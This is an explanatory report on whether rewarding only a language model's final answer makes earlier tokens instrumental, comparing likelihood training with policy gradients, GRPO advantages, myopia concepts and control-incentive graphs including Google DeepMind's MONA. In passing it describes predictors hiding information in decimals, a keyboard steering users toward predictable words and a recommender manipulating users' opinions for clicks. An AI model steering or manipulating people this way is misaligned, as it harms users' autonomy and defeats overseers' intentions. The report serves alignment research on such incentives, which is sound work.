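# Does rewarding outcomes make every step of a model's computation about the outcome?

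## Rewards, tokens and what it means for a step to look ahead

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose a model writes a 300-token solution to an algebra problem. A checking program compares the last line with the known answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Nobody marks the earlier lines. The tenth token might be the "x" in "let x be the number of tickets", which is one of several sensible ways to begin. Training will still make that "x" a little more or less likely, and the direction depends on a score that arrived 290 tokens later.

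The same model first learned to write in a different way, by training on an enormous amount of existing text. At every position, training raised the probability of the token that came next. If the tenth token was "x", then "x" was the target for that position, regardless of what came later.

Researchers disagree about whether grading only a model's answer makes every token a means to that answer, and whether the model must therefore be looking ahead as it writes. They disagree partly about what networks do and partly about what the terms mean.

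### Policies, episodes and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a function that takes the current situation and gives a probability to each possible action. A language model fits this description, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Much of the field calls the trained system an "agent" instead. A forum essay, *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, recommends "policy" as the neutral word because "agent" assumes something about what training has produced. The essay points out that researchers were already using "agent" in 1995, well before deep learning. The habit therefore can't have come from anything they had learned about large networks.

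An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, and reward is counted over the whole episode. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats one prompt and its completion as an episode. A *step* is one token or one action, along with the computation that produced it. The natural step is a token when a model writes a proof, but when a system books a flight, it may be an action such as submitting a form, which can take many tokens.

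Treating a whole completion as a single action doesn't settle whether the model looks ahead when it produces the tenth token. Lambert describes the usual set-up this way, with one reward for the entire completion. On that description, the tenth token has no later steps to serve because it is only part of one step. But the network still produces the tokens one after another, each depending on the ones before it, and the update still changes the probability of each.

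An *outcome reward* scores only the end result, such as the 1 or 0 for the algebra answer. A *process reward* scores an individual step, like a teacher's tick beside each correct line. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 290 steps later counts for about 5 percent of its original amount. With γ = 0, only immediate reward counts. Lambert reports that training on human preferences usually sets γ = 1, so the tenth token and the last token are both credited with the full score.

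*Likelihood training* updates a model to raise the probability of each next token in an existing text. A *policy gradient* update makes the tokens that the model itself sampled more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. In *trajectory-level credit*, the reward comes at the end and the update adjusts every earlier step by it. The formulas for likelihood training and policy gradients differ mainly in where the tokens come from and what number multiplies each token's term.

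A current model has usually gone through several rounds of both likelihood training and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was trained from a base model that had already learned from ordinary text. Its developers began with likelihood training on more than 100,000 worked samples of reasoning, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then did more likelihood training, on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a mixed round of reinforcement learning. They had drawn those 800,000 samples from the model and kept only the ones that passed a filter, so even the "existing text" for that stage was partly selected by result. If such a model prepares for a later token, it is hard to tell which stage is responsible.

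### Three questions inside one word

Failure to look ahead is usually called "myopia". LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, has an index page for posts on *Myopia*, which defines it as short-sightedness in planning and decision-making. That definition covers at least three different things. This report takes its division from *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), which is about large language models (LLMs).

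In one sense, a step looks ahead if the computation behind a token takes any account of what may come later. Someone watching a chess match who tries to guess the next move has to work out how the opponent would reply, and perhaps the reply to that, although the guess is a single move. The same is true of janus's example, a network that predicts the next move in a written record of a game. What may come later is useful evidence about the present token. Janus calls a complete lack of such looking ahead *cognitive myopia*, and pretraining does not favour it. A model can be far-sighted in this sense even if nobody has rewarded it for an outcome.

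Whether training shapes the internal activations at one position to serve later positions is a separate question. A student in an oral exam can answer "yes" to an easy question and use the pause to start thinking about the hard question that will follow, without changing the first answer. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, can do something similar. At each position, the network computes layers of activations, which are long lists of numbers, and later positions read them through a mechanism called attention. During training, an error at a later position produces corrections that pass back along the same connections. The computation at token ten therefore receives corrections from token eleven, token forty and so on, as well as its own. Through this *hidden-state route*, later training terms influence an earlier step's activations without needing to change the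 token that the step emits.

The essay illustrates this with the words "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is very probably "is", and nothing about Paris helps to predict it. But if the location will matter ten words later, a network benefits from looking it up early. By janus's definition, a model has *value myopia* (or prediction myopia, if it only predicts) when it optimizes only for the accuracy of the very next prediction. Ordinary pretraining does not meet that definition. The essay also argues that a model will give up some accuracy on the next token to do better over the whole sequence. In the discussion beneath the essay, Caspar Oesterheld adds that this sacrifice arises only when capacity is scarce, which seems right, because a network with room to spare could do both jobs in full.

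Carlsmith had this route in mind when distinguishing, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, between the stretch of activity that developers naturally call an episode and the stretch over which training actually pressures a model to optimize. Carlsmith warns against confusing the two, as someone would by calling a single next-token prediction an episode and inferring that nothing pressures a language model to think further ahead.

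The remaining question is whether a model emits a token because of the token's effects. A flea-market buyer who offers 20 for a lamp that would be a bargain at 40 says "20" to influence the seller's reply, not to report anything accurately. Likelihood training on human text gives a model no incentive to do the equivalent, because the text already exists, and the probabilities the model assigns to candidates for the tenth token don't change the eleventh. janus calls this *consequence-blindness*, and adds that the argument weakens once the training text includes the output of language models. Under an outcome reward, however, each sampled token becomes part of what the model reads when it writes everything after it, and the final score depends on how that text turns out. The influence of later reward on which token a step emits is the *output route*.

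Oesterheld gives a toy example in which the hidden-state route is open but the output route is shut. A shared component reads an input and summarizes it internally. One predictor uses the summary to produce a first number, and another uses the summary and the true first number to produce a second. Suppose the input is 10, the first number is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second is the eleventh, 89. Suppose also that the second predictor is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers by itself. The first predictor could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second predictor only has to add.

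Training does not encourage the trick. Errors on the second number never adjust the predictor of the first, and the predictor of the second is given the true 55 whatever the first one predicts. Errors on both numbers do adjust the shared component, so if it is small, it will give up some accuracy on one number to gain accuracy on the other. The network as a whole therefore prepares for a later prediction, but none of its outputs is trained to make a later output easier to predict.

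Oesterheld notes that the shared component's indifference to outputs depends on giving the second predictor the true first number. If the second predictor instead receives the network's own first answer during training, and corrections can flow back through that answer, training pushes the shared component to influence it. Reinforcement learning on whole solutions always feeds a model's own tokens back to it, but the credit passes through the reward, not through the tokens themselves.

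The forum writer porby makes a related distinction between short-sighted outputs and short-sighted thought. A model may consider the future at length to get the present token right, and may share its computation with later tokens, without taking any action for the sake of a later token. porby wants separate words for these and uses "instrumentality" for the degree to which a model takes actions as means to something else. An *instrumental step* is therefore a step selected for what it leads to rather than for being correct in itself.

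### Short-sighted training and short-sighted models

All of this can describe a training process or the network it produces, and the two need not match. *Myopic training* concerns which later events can influence the update to a step, while *myopic cognition* concerns whether the trained network's computation ignores the future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay from March 2021, distinguishes the two and argues that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

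*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a method from Google DeepMind, depends on the difference between short-sighted optimization and short-sighted behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the sum of present and future reward, while MONA optimizes only the reward for the current action, which is the same as setting γ to 0. Farquhar and colleagues do not expect this to produce a system that acts only for the moment, since models trained on next-token prediction already write coherent paragraphs. They also add foresight on purpose, by having an overseer estimate how useful each action will be later and including that estimate in the immediate reward.

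A model's goals can also extend beyond the period that training rewards. Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. A model with the goal "collect coins over all time" might earn just as much reward in those ten minutes. If so, the reward would not directly favor the shorter goal, and ten-minute training could produce a model whose goal has no time limit.

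The mismatch can also run the other way, which matters more for the algebra problem. A pupil who lost marks for leaving out units may now write "cm" after every length without thinking about marks, even though the marks explain the habit. Similarly, reward at the end of many episodes may have selected a token for what it led to, which makes it an instrumental step, but the computation that now emits it may contain nothing about the ending. "Chosen for its effects" is therefore ambiguous, since the selection may happen slowly over thousands of updates or inside the network as it generates the token. Showing that a model performs *forward-looking computation*, meaning computation that represents or prepares for later steps, requires evidence from its activations and not just a history of rewards.

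### The question and three answers to it

Distinguishing these terms splits the question into two. A policy gradient adjusts an early token according to a reward that arrives at the end of the episode. Does that make the token an instrumental step? And does it make the computation that produces the token more forward-looking than likelihood training would have?

According to porby, delayed reward turns early steps into means to an end, because if a policy earns reward only after a long run of actions, the value of almost all its actions must lie in what they lead to.

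A rival view is that likelihood training already produces lookahead, so outcome reward adds less than the contrast between the two methods suggests. On this view, models learn to look ahead because anticipating later text helps them predict the next token, and because gradients from errors on later tokens flow back through attention to earlier activations.

The remaining position is that rewarding outcomes need not produce planning. On this view, an update that strengthens whatever came before a reward can build up habits like the pupil's, and anyone who expects planning must explain how these weight changes would produce a planner when those of pretraining would not.

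These answers conflict less often than their defenders' language suggests. Someone could accept that outcome reward selects tokens for their effects, that pretraining had already given the network the ability to anticipate later text, and that neither fact settles whether the network anticipates anything when it writes "let x". The defenders disagree more sharply about how much the output route adds to what the hidden-state route already does, which depends first on how each kind of update affects an early token.

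## What likelihood training and policy gradients each tell an early token

Both kinds of training adjust a network's weights by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases some quantity. That quantity is the log-probability of existing text in likelihood training, and the average reward of the text the model writes in policy gradient methods.

### The same term with a different multiplier

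Let sₜ stand for everything the model has in front of it at position t, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before t. The policy, π, gives the next token yₜ a probability π(yₜ | sₜ). The probability of a whole text y is the product of these probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If ∇ means "the gradient with respect to the weights", likelihood training on a text of T tokens follows

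∇ log π(y) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ).

In likelihood training, each token contributes one term to the loss, with a multiplier of 1. The tenth token's term depends only on the prompt and the first ten tokens, so it would be the same whether the text went on to reach a right or wrong answer.

A policy gradient method instead adjusts the weights to increase the average reward, J = Σ π(y) R(y), where the sum runs over every text the model could write and R(y) is the checker's reward for that text. R(y) doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ ∇π(y) R(y). There are far too many possible texts to compute this sum directly. We also can't estimate it in this form by averaging over texts sampled from the model, because its terms aren't weighted by the texts' probabilities.

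The log-derivative step turns it into such an average. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and therefore ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[ R(y) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ],

where E means the average over texts that the model samples. A trainer can now let the model write some solutions, score them, and average the results. The division by π hidden in the logarithm corrects for how often each choice comes up, as Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, point out. Without it, a token that the model samples four times as often as another would get four times as many updates merely for being popular.

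The formula doesn't require a derivative of the reward. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, stress that this kind of estimator needs only sampled values and works even when the reward jumps abruptly, so a program that returns 1 or 0 can supply the reward. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the outside world either. If a booking website replies between the model's actions, the probabilities of its replies are factors in the probability of the episode, but they don't depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero.

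Williams (1992) developed this method, which he called REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In the episodic version, a network acts for a fixed number of steps and receives a single reward at the end. The algorithm sums the log-probability gradients for each weight over the episode, then multiplies each total by the reward. Williams proved that if all the weights share one learning rate, the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. The method was very slow in early simulations, which Williams attributed to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

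When successful solutions get a reward of 1, failed ones get 0, and nothing is subtracted from these rewards, policy gradient training is very similar to likelihood training. Failed solutions add nothing to the gradient, and each successful solution adds exactly the gradient that likelihood training would compute on the same text. In a successful solution, the "x" in "let x be the number of tickets" therefore gets the same term under both methods. The methods differ in where the text comes from. In policy gradient training, the model writes the solutions, only those that pass a test contribute, and the model writes new ones after each update.

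### Which rewards count toward which tokens

The formula above multiplies every token's term by the whole reward. This makes sense for an outcome reward, because the only score comes after the last token. But suppose a teacher marks the three lines of a solution 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. The first line's mark was settled before the model began the second line, so it seems wrong for that mark to affect the second line's tokens.

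On average, it doesn't. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so any change to the weights that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. In symbols, with the sum running over every possible next token a,

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Once the model reaches position t, an earlier reward is a constant that multiplies this average, and since the average is zero, so is the product. Earlier rewards add noise to individual updates without changing their expected direction, so a trainer can leave them out. A token in the second line then has a multiplier of 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 2. Schulman and colleagues prove the general result that each sampled variable's log-probability gradient needs to be multiplied only by the rewards that variable can affect.

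*Partial Policy Gradients for RL in LLMs* (Mathur, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) leaves out some of the later rewards too. Its greedy version keeps only the current step's reward, so the second line's tokens would have a multiplier of 0. Its K-step version keeps K rewards, starting with the current one. Neither version follows the full gradient of total reward, but both give less noisy estimates. In the paper's experiments, models played personas in long dialogues, with each reply as one step, and the best K depended on the domain and the amount of training data. A trainer using a policy gradient can therefore still choose how many later rewards count toward each step.

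The identity that removes earlier rewards also lets a trainer subtract any number that depends only on the text so far, which is how baselines work. A natural choice is V(s), the average reward still to come from situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the average reward still to come if the model emits token a there. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If we average over everything that might happen after token t, the later reward in its multiplier becomes Q, and subtracting V turns Q into the advantage. So

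∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, yₜ) ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ].

This is one form of the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved for any policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. Their version multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's Q, then sums over all actions and situations, weighting each situation by how often the policy reaches it.

Changing the weights also changes which situations the model gets into, and some are much better than others. The policy gradient theorem needs no separate term for this, because the benefit of getting into a good situation is already included in the Q of the earlier choice that led there. The proof starts from the value of a single situation. The gradient of that value is the effect of choosing differently now plus the average gradient of the value of the next situation. That second part splits in the same way,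 and so on to the end of the episode, until only the effects of individual choices remain. For example, if "let x be the number of tickets" sets up an equation that the model can usually solve, the credit for that appears in the advantage of "x".

No single update shows this advantage, however. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains that every token in an answer then gets the same number. It reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, average about 23,000 tokens, so an update can credit all of those tokens equally for one correct answer. The tenth token's advantage emerges only over many attempts, as the effects of the other tokens average out.

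*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proposes dividing credit among an answer's tokens according to how uncertain the model was at each one. The method reinforces uncertain choices more strongly when an answer does better than average, and penalizes confident choices more strongly when it does worse. This weighting is a design choice, since uncertainty at a token doesn't measure how much the token affected the result.

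### The pull on one output score

The log-probability gradient covers every weight in the network, so it is easier to picture at the network's last step. There, the network produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Raising the score of token a changes the log-probability of the token that appears at a rate of 1 − π(a | s) if that token is a, and −π(a | s) if it is any other. The *pull* on a's score is the average of this rate times the multiplier of the token that appears.

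In likelihood training the multiplier is 1 and the average runs over the data. If a follows s in a fraction p(a | s) of the data, the pull on its score is

p(a | s) − π(a | s).

In a policy gradient the average runs over the model's own samples, with the advantage as the multiplier. The model samples a with probability π(a | s), which contributes π(a | s) A(s, a). Every sample also contributes −π(a | s) times its own advantage, but these contributions cancel because advantages average to zero. The pull that remains is

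π(a | s) A(s, a).

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) compares the two updates for a single sample. In likelihood training, the update raises the score of the reference word and lowers the others. In reinforcement learning, the word the model sampled replaces the reference word as what the paper calls a "surrogate target", and the reward minus a baseline sets the size and direction of the change. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the policy gradient formula averaged over samples, with an extra factor for how often the policy reaches the situation. A later paper on language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), uses this formula to express the change in a token's score as the learning rate times the token's probability times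 its advantage.

Likelihood training stops changing the model's probabilities once they match the frequencies in the data, but a policy gradient keeps moving probability toward the better token as long as one available token leads to better results than another. The policy gradient's effect on a rare token is small however good the token is, because it is scaled by the token's probability, π(a | s).

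Suppose a model must begin its answer with either A or B. It chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, matching their frequencies in the data. Answers that begin with A succeed 20 percent of the time, and answers that begin with B succeed 70 percent of the time. The average success rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and each token's advantage is its success rate minus that average.

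| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, in the model and in the data | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Success rate afterwards | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Advantage | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Policy-gradient pull on the score | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Likelihood pull on the score | 0 | 0 |

The model chooses A four times as often as B, but B's advantage is four times as large as A's, so the policy gradient pushes A and B equally hard in opposite directions. Likelihood training pushes neither, because the model already begins its answers the way the data do.

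The update can be computed without knowing the advantages. In 100 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline, about 80 begin with A, of which 16 succeed, and about 20 begin with B, of which 14 succeed. Each success with A raises A's score by 0.2 units, for a total of 3.2, and each success with B lowers A's score by 0.8 units, for a total of 11.2. A's score therefore changes by −8 over 100 attempts, or −0.08 per attempt, as in the table, even though attempts beginning with A earned more total reward than those beginning with B.

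One average policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 1 would raise the probability of B from 0.20 to about 0.227 and the overall success rate from 0.30 to about 0.313. If training then went back to likelihood on the original data, the gradient on B's score would be about −0.027, which would move B's probability back toward 0.20. If policy-gradient training continued instead, and the success rates after A and B stayed the same, B's probability would rise to nearly 1.

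### Two routes back to an early step

In the example, the update favored B because of what came after it, which is the output route. Likelihood training on existing text lacks this route, which is why janus calls such training consequence-blind.

A sampled token affects the final score through the text that the model writes after it. The usual chain of derivatives can't pass through this connection, because a token is discrete and can't change by a small amount. The log-probability term in the policy gradient replaces the missing derivative. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes this term as a parameter's influence on the loss through the non-differentiable path via sampled variables.

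Using a policy gradient doesn't guarantee that later rewards will influence how the model learns to choose an early token. Suppose a trainer lets the model sample the tenth token, gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference text, and then replaces it with the reference token before the model continues. The update is a policy gradient, but the sampled token can't affect anything later, so later rewards contribute nothing to its term in the expected gradient.

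Feeding a model its own words during training isn't enough either. Ranzato and colleagues describe an earlier method, Data as Demonstrator, that sometimes gives the model its own previous word as input but always uses the next word of the reference text as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. The first "walk" led to this repetition, but the method sends no correction back through the sampled word, so the repetition doesn't discourage the model from choosing it. The output route requires that the token affect a later score and that the update credit the token with that score.

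MIXER, a method proposed by Ranzato and colleagues, opens the output route gradually. It first uses likelihood training alone, then switches the last two or three words of each sequence to REINFORCE. It moves the switch point earlier in stages until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence. On summarization, translation and image captioning, MIXER beat likelihood training alone by 1 to 3 points on standard measures of overlap with reference texts. At the intermediate stages, the same network produced early words that had no output route and final words that did.

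The hidden-state route doesn't depend on sampling at all. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, isolate it by imagining that the network has a separate copy of its weights at each position. Because later positions read earlier activations through attention, the prediction at position j depends on the copies at every position up to j. Let ∇ᵢ be the gradient with respect to the copy at position i. The likelihood gradient then becomes a double sum,

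Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢ log π(yⱼ | sⱼ), with j running from i to T.

The terms with j equal to i adjust each position's computation for its own prediction, and the others adjust it for later predictions. A 300-token text has 300 terms for positions' own predictions and 44,850 for later ones, 290 of which belong to the tenth position. These counts don't measure the terms' size. Many of the later terms may be close to zero, so Wu and colleagues also trained models without them.

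Doing the same to the policy gradient gives

E[ Σᵢ Σⱼ A(sⱼ, yⱼ) ∇ᵢ log π(yⱼ | sⱼ) ].

Gradients from later tokens still flow back through the hidden states, but each later token's term is now multiplied by an advantage. Likelihood training always adjusts the activations at position ten to make the later tokens in the text more probable. Under an outcome reward, the adjustment makes later tokens more probable if they tended to lead to success and less probable if they tended to lead to failure. Both methods use ordinary backpropagation. Williams explained that, for networks whose only randomness is in their outputs, the policy-gradient algorithm inserts the appropriate term at each output and then backpropagates as usual.

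In the two-token example, suppose the model writes one more token after B, either C or D. Only C succeeds, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, which accounts for the 70 percent success rate. In the data, C always follows B for this prompt. Once the first token is B, likelihood training pulls C's score by 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and D's by −0.3. Under the policy gradient, C has an advantage of +0.3 and D of −0.7, so the pulls are +0.21 and −0.21. In both cases, the corrections also travel back through attention to the computation that produced the first token, so likelihood training can change that computation even though it exerts no pull on the scores of A and B.

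Now suppose the checker accepts D and rejects C. The policy-gradient pulls become −0.21 for C and +0.21 for D, and the corrections that reach the first position also reverse. The likelihood pulls stay at +0.3 and −0.3 because the data haven't changed. An outcome reward therefore affects an early step by both routes. It raises or lowers the probability of the step's token depending on what follows, and it shifts the step's activations to support later tokens that lead to higher reward.

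### What the gradient leaves open

A pull of +0.08 on B's score does not determine how the network will produce a higher score for B. The change to each weight is the sum, over the output scores, of the pull on each score multiplied by how sensitive that score is to the weight. An update therefore works mostly through whatever already influences the scores. If the network has a tendency to score B highly on every prompt, that tendency may grow. If it has some internal estimate of how well each opening tends to turn out, and that estimate already affects B's score, the update may strengthen that effect instead.

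Williams describes REINFORCE as essentially measuring the correlation between variations in local behavior and the resulting variations in overall performance. In the example, the signal reflects only that answers beginning with B succeed more often, not why they do.

The policy-gradient formula also holds for a policy with almost no internal computation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* derives it for a table that stores one score for each action in each situation, and proves that such a table approaches the best possible policy if training can start from every situation. A table trained on the two-token problem would come to choose B almost every time because B leads to success, which would make B an instrumental step. But at the first token the table only looks up two stored numbers, and neither C nor D plays any part in that.

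Likelihood training also doesn't specify how a model should arrive at its predictions. A lookup table can match the frequency of every move in a set of recorded chess games by storing those frequencies, as long as it is only given positions from those games. A network given new positions may have to look ahead, as in janus's chess example. In both cases, the log-likelihood gradient for each score is the data frequency minus the model's probability.

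## The case that delayed rewards turn each step into a means

In a 2023 essay on instrumentality, porby uses the example of a program learning a video game that gives a single reward, for winning, after several thousand moves. Every move before the last earns nothing, so porby argues that if the program learns to win, it has learned thousands of moves that are worth making only for what they lead to.

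The argument has three premises:

1. Almost no step has a reward of its own.
2. Training credits each step with the reward that arrives later in the episode.
3. Each step changes the situation that later steps start from.

If all three hold, training can favor one early step over another only because of what tends to follow it, which makes the step a means to an end.

A language model that writes solutions for a checking program satisfies all three premises. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) notes that the vast majority of a model's tokens and intermediate reasoning steps have no reward signal of their own, and that even a process reward usually covers a step of many tokens. The other two premises hold under GRPO, since each sampled token becomes part of the model's next input and every token in an answer gets the same multiplier. *From P(y|x) to P(y)*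 (2026) describes a version in which the trainer also divides that multiplier by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each token in a correct answer then gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an example from real models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, which were trained with GRPO for 300 updates on mathematics problems. Training made certain effective openings more likely, but given the same text so far, the trained and untrained models assigned similar probabilities to the tokens that came next. Forcing an untrained model to start with an effective opening brought its accuracy close to a trained model's. Such an opening is neither right nor wrong as mathematics, so it must have become more likely because the answers that began with it tended to succeed.

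### Credit for later reward, whatever the method's name

According to porby, a model that predicts text and gets an immediate grade for each token has little use for intermediate steps, because its output directly earns the grade. If the model instead writes a long passage, a critic scores it, and the later scores count toward the earlier tokens, then the choice of early tokens becomes partly instrumental, because training favors early tokens that tend to raise the critic's scores for later ones. For example, a critic that rewards good punchlines will train a model to write set-ups, even though the set-ups aren't funny in themselves.

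The critic matters here because, if the trainer instead compared the model's passage with a fixed reference text, the later targets would stay the same whatever the model wrote early on. porby notes that the model could still accept a worse early token to do better on later ones, but it would have fewer ways to make the later tokens easier.

In porby's most elaborate example, a model has to cross a physical environment, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it can output a single prediction. That prediction could be identical to a text model's, but every action before it is a means to making it.

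None of this depends on calling the method reinforcement learning. porby grants that reinforcement learning can imitate a predictor's training, though less efficiently and with some risk that training collapses. To see how, take the earlier trainer who rewards a sampled token only if it matches the reference token, y, and then puts the reference token in its place. If a match earns 1/π(y | s) instead of 1, and the trainer treats this reward as a constant, the average update is

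π(y | s) × [1/π(y | s)] × ∇ log π(y | s) = ∇ log π(y | s),

which is the likelihood gradient. The inefficiency is easy to see. If y has a probability of 0.01, about 99 samples in 100 earn nothing, and the other one earns a reward of 100.

Likelihood training can also have the same effect as reinforcement learning. In the earlier two-token example, 16 of the 30 successful answers began with A and 14 with B. Suppose a developer keeps those 30 answers and runs ordinary likelihood training on them. B opens 47 percent of these answers, so training pulls its probability up from 20 percent. The update formula contains no reward, but B becomes more likely because of what came after it. The pull on B is +0.27, which equals the earlier policy-gradient pull of +0.08 divided by the overall success rate of 0.30.

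*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) extends this approach. It notes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning already share a likelihood rule and differ mainly in their data, and it builds on a likelihood interpretation of reinforcement learning to fit reinforcement learning into the same framework. Credit for later results therefore makes early steps instrumental, and that credit can come through a multiplier or through the choice of training data.

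### Why fixed text gives no reason to steer

Likelihood training on text that nobody has selected by outcome doesn't credit a prediction for what comes after it. The text already exists, so the model's prediction of one word can't change the next word or the context for predicting it.

Suppose a phrase continues with "thank" in half the training texts and "the" in the other half. After "thank", the next word is "you", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. After "the", almost any noun can follow, and the model gives the actual one a probability of 0.05. Steering the text toward "thank" would make the next word much easier to predict.

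The training penalty for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the model raised its probability for "thank" from 0.5 to 0.9, its average penalty at that position would rise from 0.69 to 1.20. Its average penalty at the next position would stay at 1.55, because half the texts continue with "the" no matter what the model predicted. The total penalty across the two positions would therefore rise by 0.51.

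Now suppose the model runs in a phone keyboard that inserts the word itself, and is scored on how well it predicts the next word the user types. If the same words follow as before, inserting "thank" nine times in ten cuts the average penalty on the next word from 1.55 to 0.39. If training credits the inserted word with that reduction, it will push the model toward "thank", whatever the user meant to write.

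janus's term "consequence-blindness" describes this difference. According to janus, one of the most common confusions in discussions of short-sighted language models is between predicting text accurately and steering it to be more predictable.

Consequence-blindness is a claim about what training encourages, so it doesn't rule out every kind of steering. porby points out that when several predictions would score equally well, likelihood training doesn't discourage the model from choosing one that would make itself come true. A consequence-blind model can also write out a plan for seizing power, because people in its training text make such plans. janus argues that such a plan serves the character the model is writing, not the model itself.

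Repeated training can reward steering even when no single update does. Suppose a company retrains its keyboard every month on messages that the keyboard helped to write, and keeps whichever version makes the fewest errors. The company's choice between versions rewards keyboards that steer users toward predictable messages.

### When sampled tokens feed scored ones

The argument for consequence-blindness requires that the model's outputs never become its inputs during training. Reinforcement learning on reasoning text violates this condition, even when the text the model has to predict is fixed.

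Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, bring this kind of training into pretraining. At some position in an ordinary document, the model writes a short passage of reasoning, c, and then predicts the document's real next word, x, with that reasoning in view. A slowly updated average of the model's past weights, p̄, predicts the same word without any reasoning. The reward is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context).

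If the reasoning raises the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The update treats this reward as a constant and adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

The document contains no target for those reasoning tokens, so they can gain probability only by improving the prediction that follows. Training therefore selects them as means. The reward comes at the very next word of the document, so a step can be instrumental without thousands of other steps between it and the reward. With this method, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0. Continuing ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9.

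*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a similar task, in which the model writes its reasoning and then guesses the document's next word. There too, the reasoning has no reference text, and it affects the score only through the guess.

### Control incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) provide a way to state the argument formally. They draw a decision problem as a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence. One node is the decision, D. Some nodes are utilities, which the decision-maker is supposed to maximize, and the rest are facts about the world. In one example, a system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and the opinions both influence how much the user clicks.

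Let U be the total utility, and let X be some fact about the world. Write U(X_d) for the utility that would result if the decision stayed as it was but X took the value it would have had under another decision, d. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some d. In the example, imagine showing the user the same posts but giving them the opinions they would have formed after more inflammatory ones. If the expected number of clicks changes under every optimal policy, the system has a control incentive on the user's opinions.

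Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph *admits* such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to a utility. If there is no chain, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so the two expectations are equal. If there is a chain, some choice of numbers makes them differ. Designers can therefore remove an incentive by cutting the chain. For example, they could reward the posting system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

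Farquhar and colleagues apply this criterion to a single action, aᵢ, in a longer episode. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts as a utility for that action, and for each later time j there is a chain

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ,

where sᵢ is the state that the action leads to. Their Theorem 3.1 concludes that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from time i to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the only utilities for aᵢ are its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of it. The action still influences the later states, but no arrow leads from those states back to either utility. The incentive therefore covers only sᵢ and the two immediate rewards, a difference that also appeared in the behavior of the agents they trained.

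The theorem's result for MONA is stronger than its result for ordinary agents. The theorem states that an ordinary agent *has* the incentives, but the proof uses the chain criterion, which shows only that the graph allows them. If every later state earned the same reward, for example, the agent would gain nothing by using an early action to control which state came next. The MONA result holds whatever the numbers are, because there can't be an incentive without a chain.

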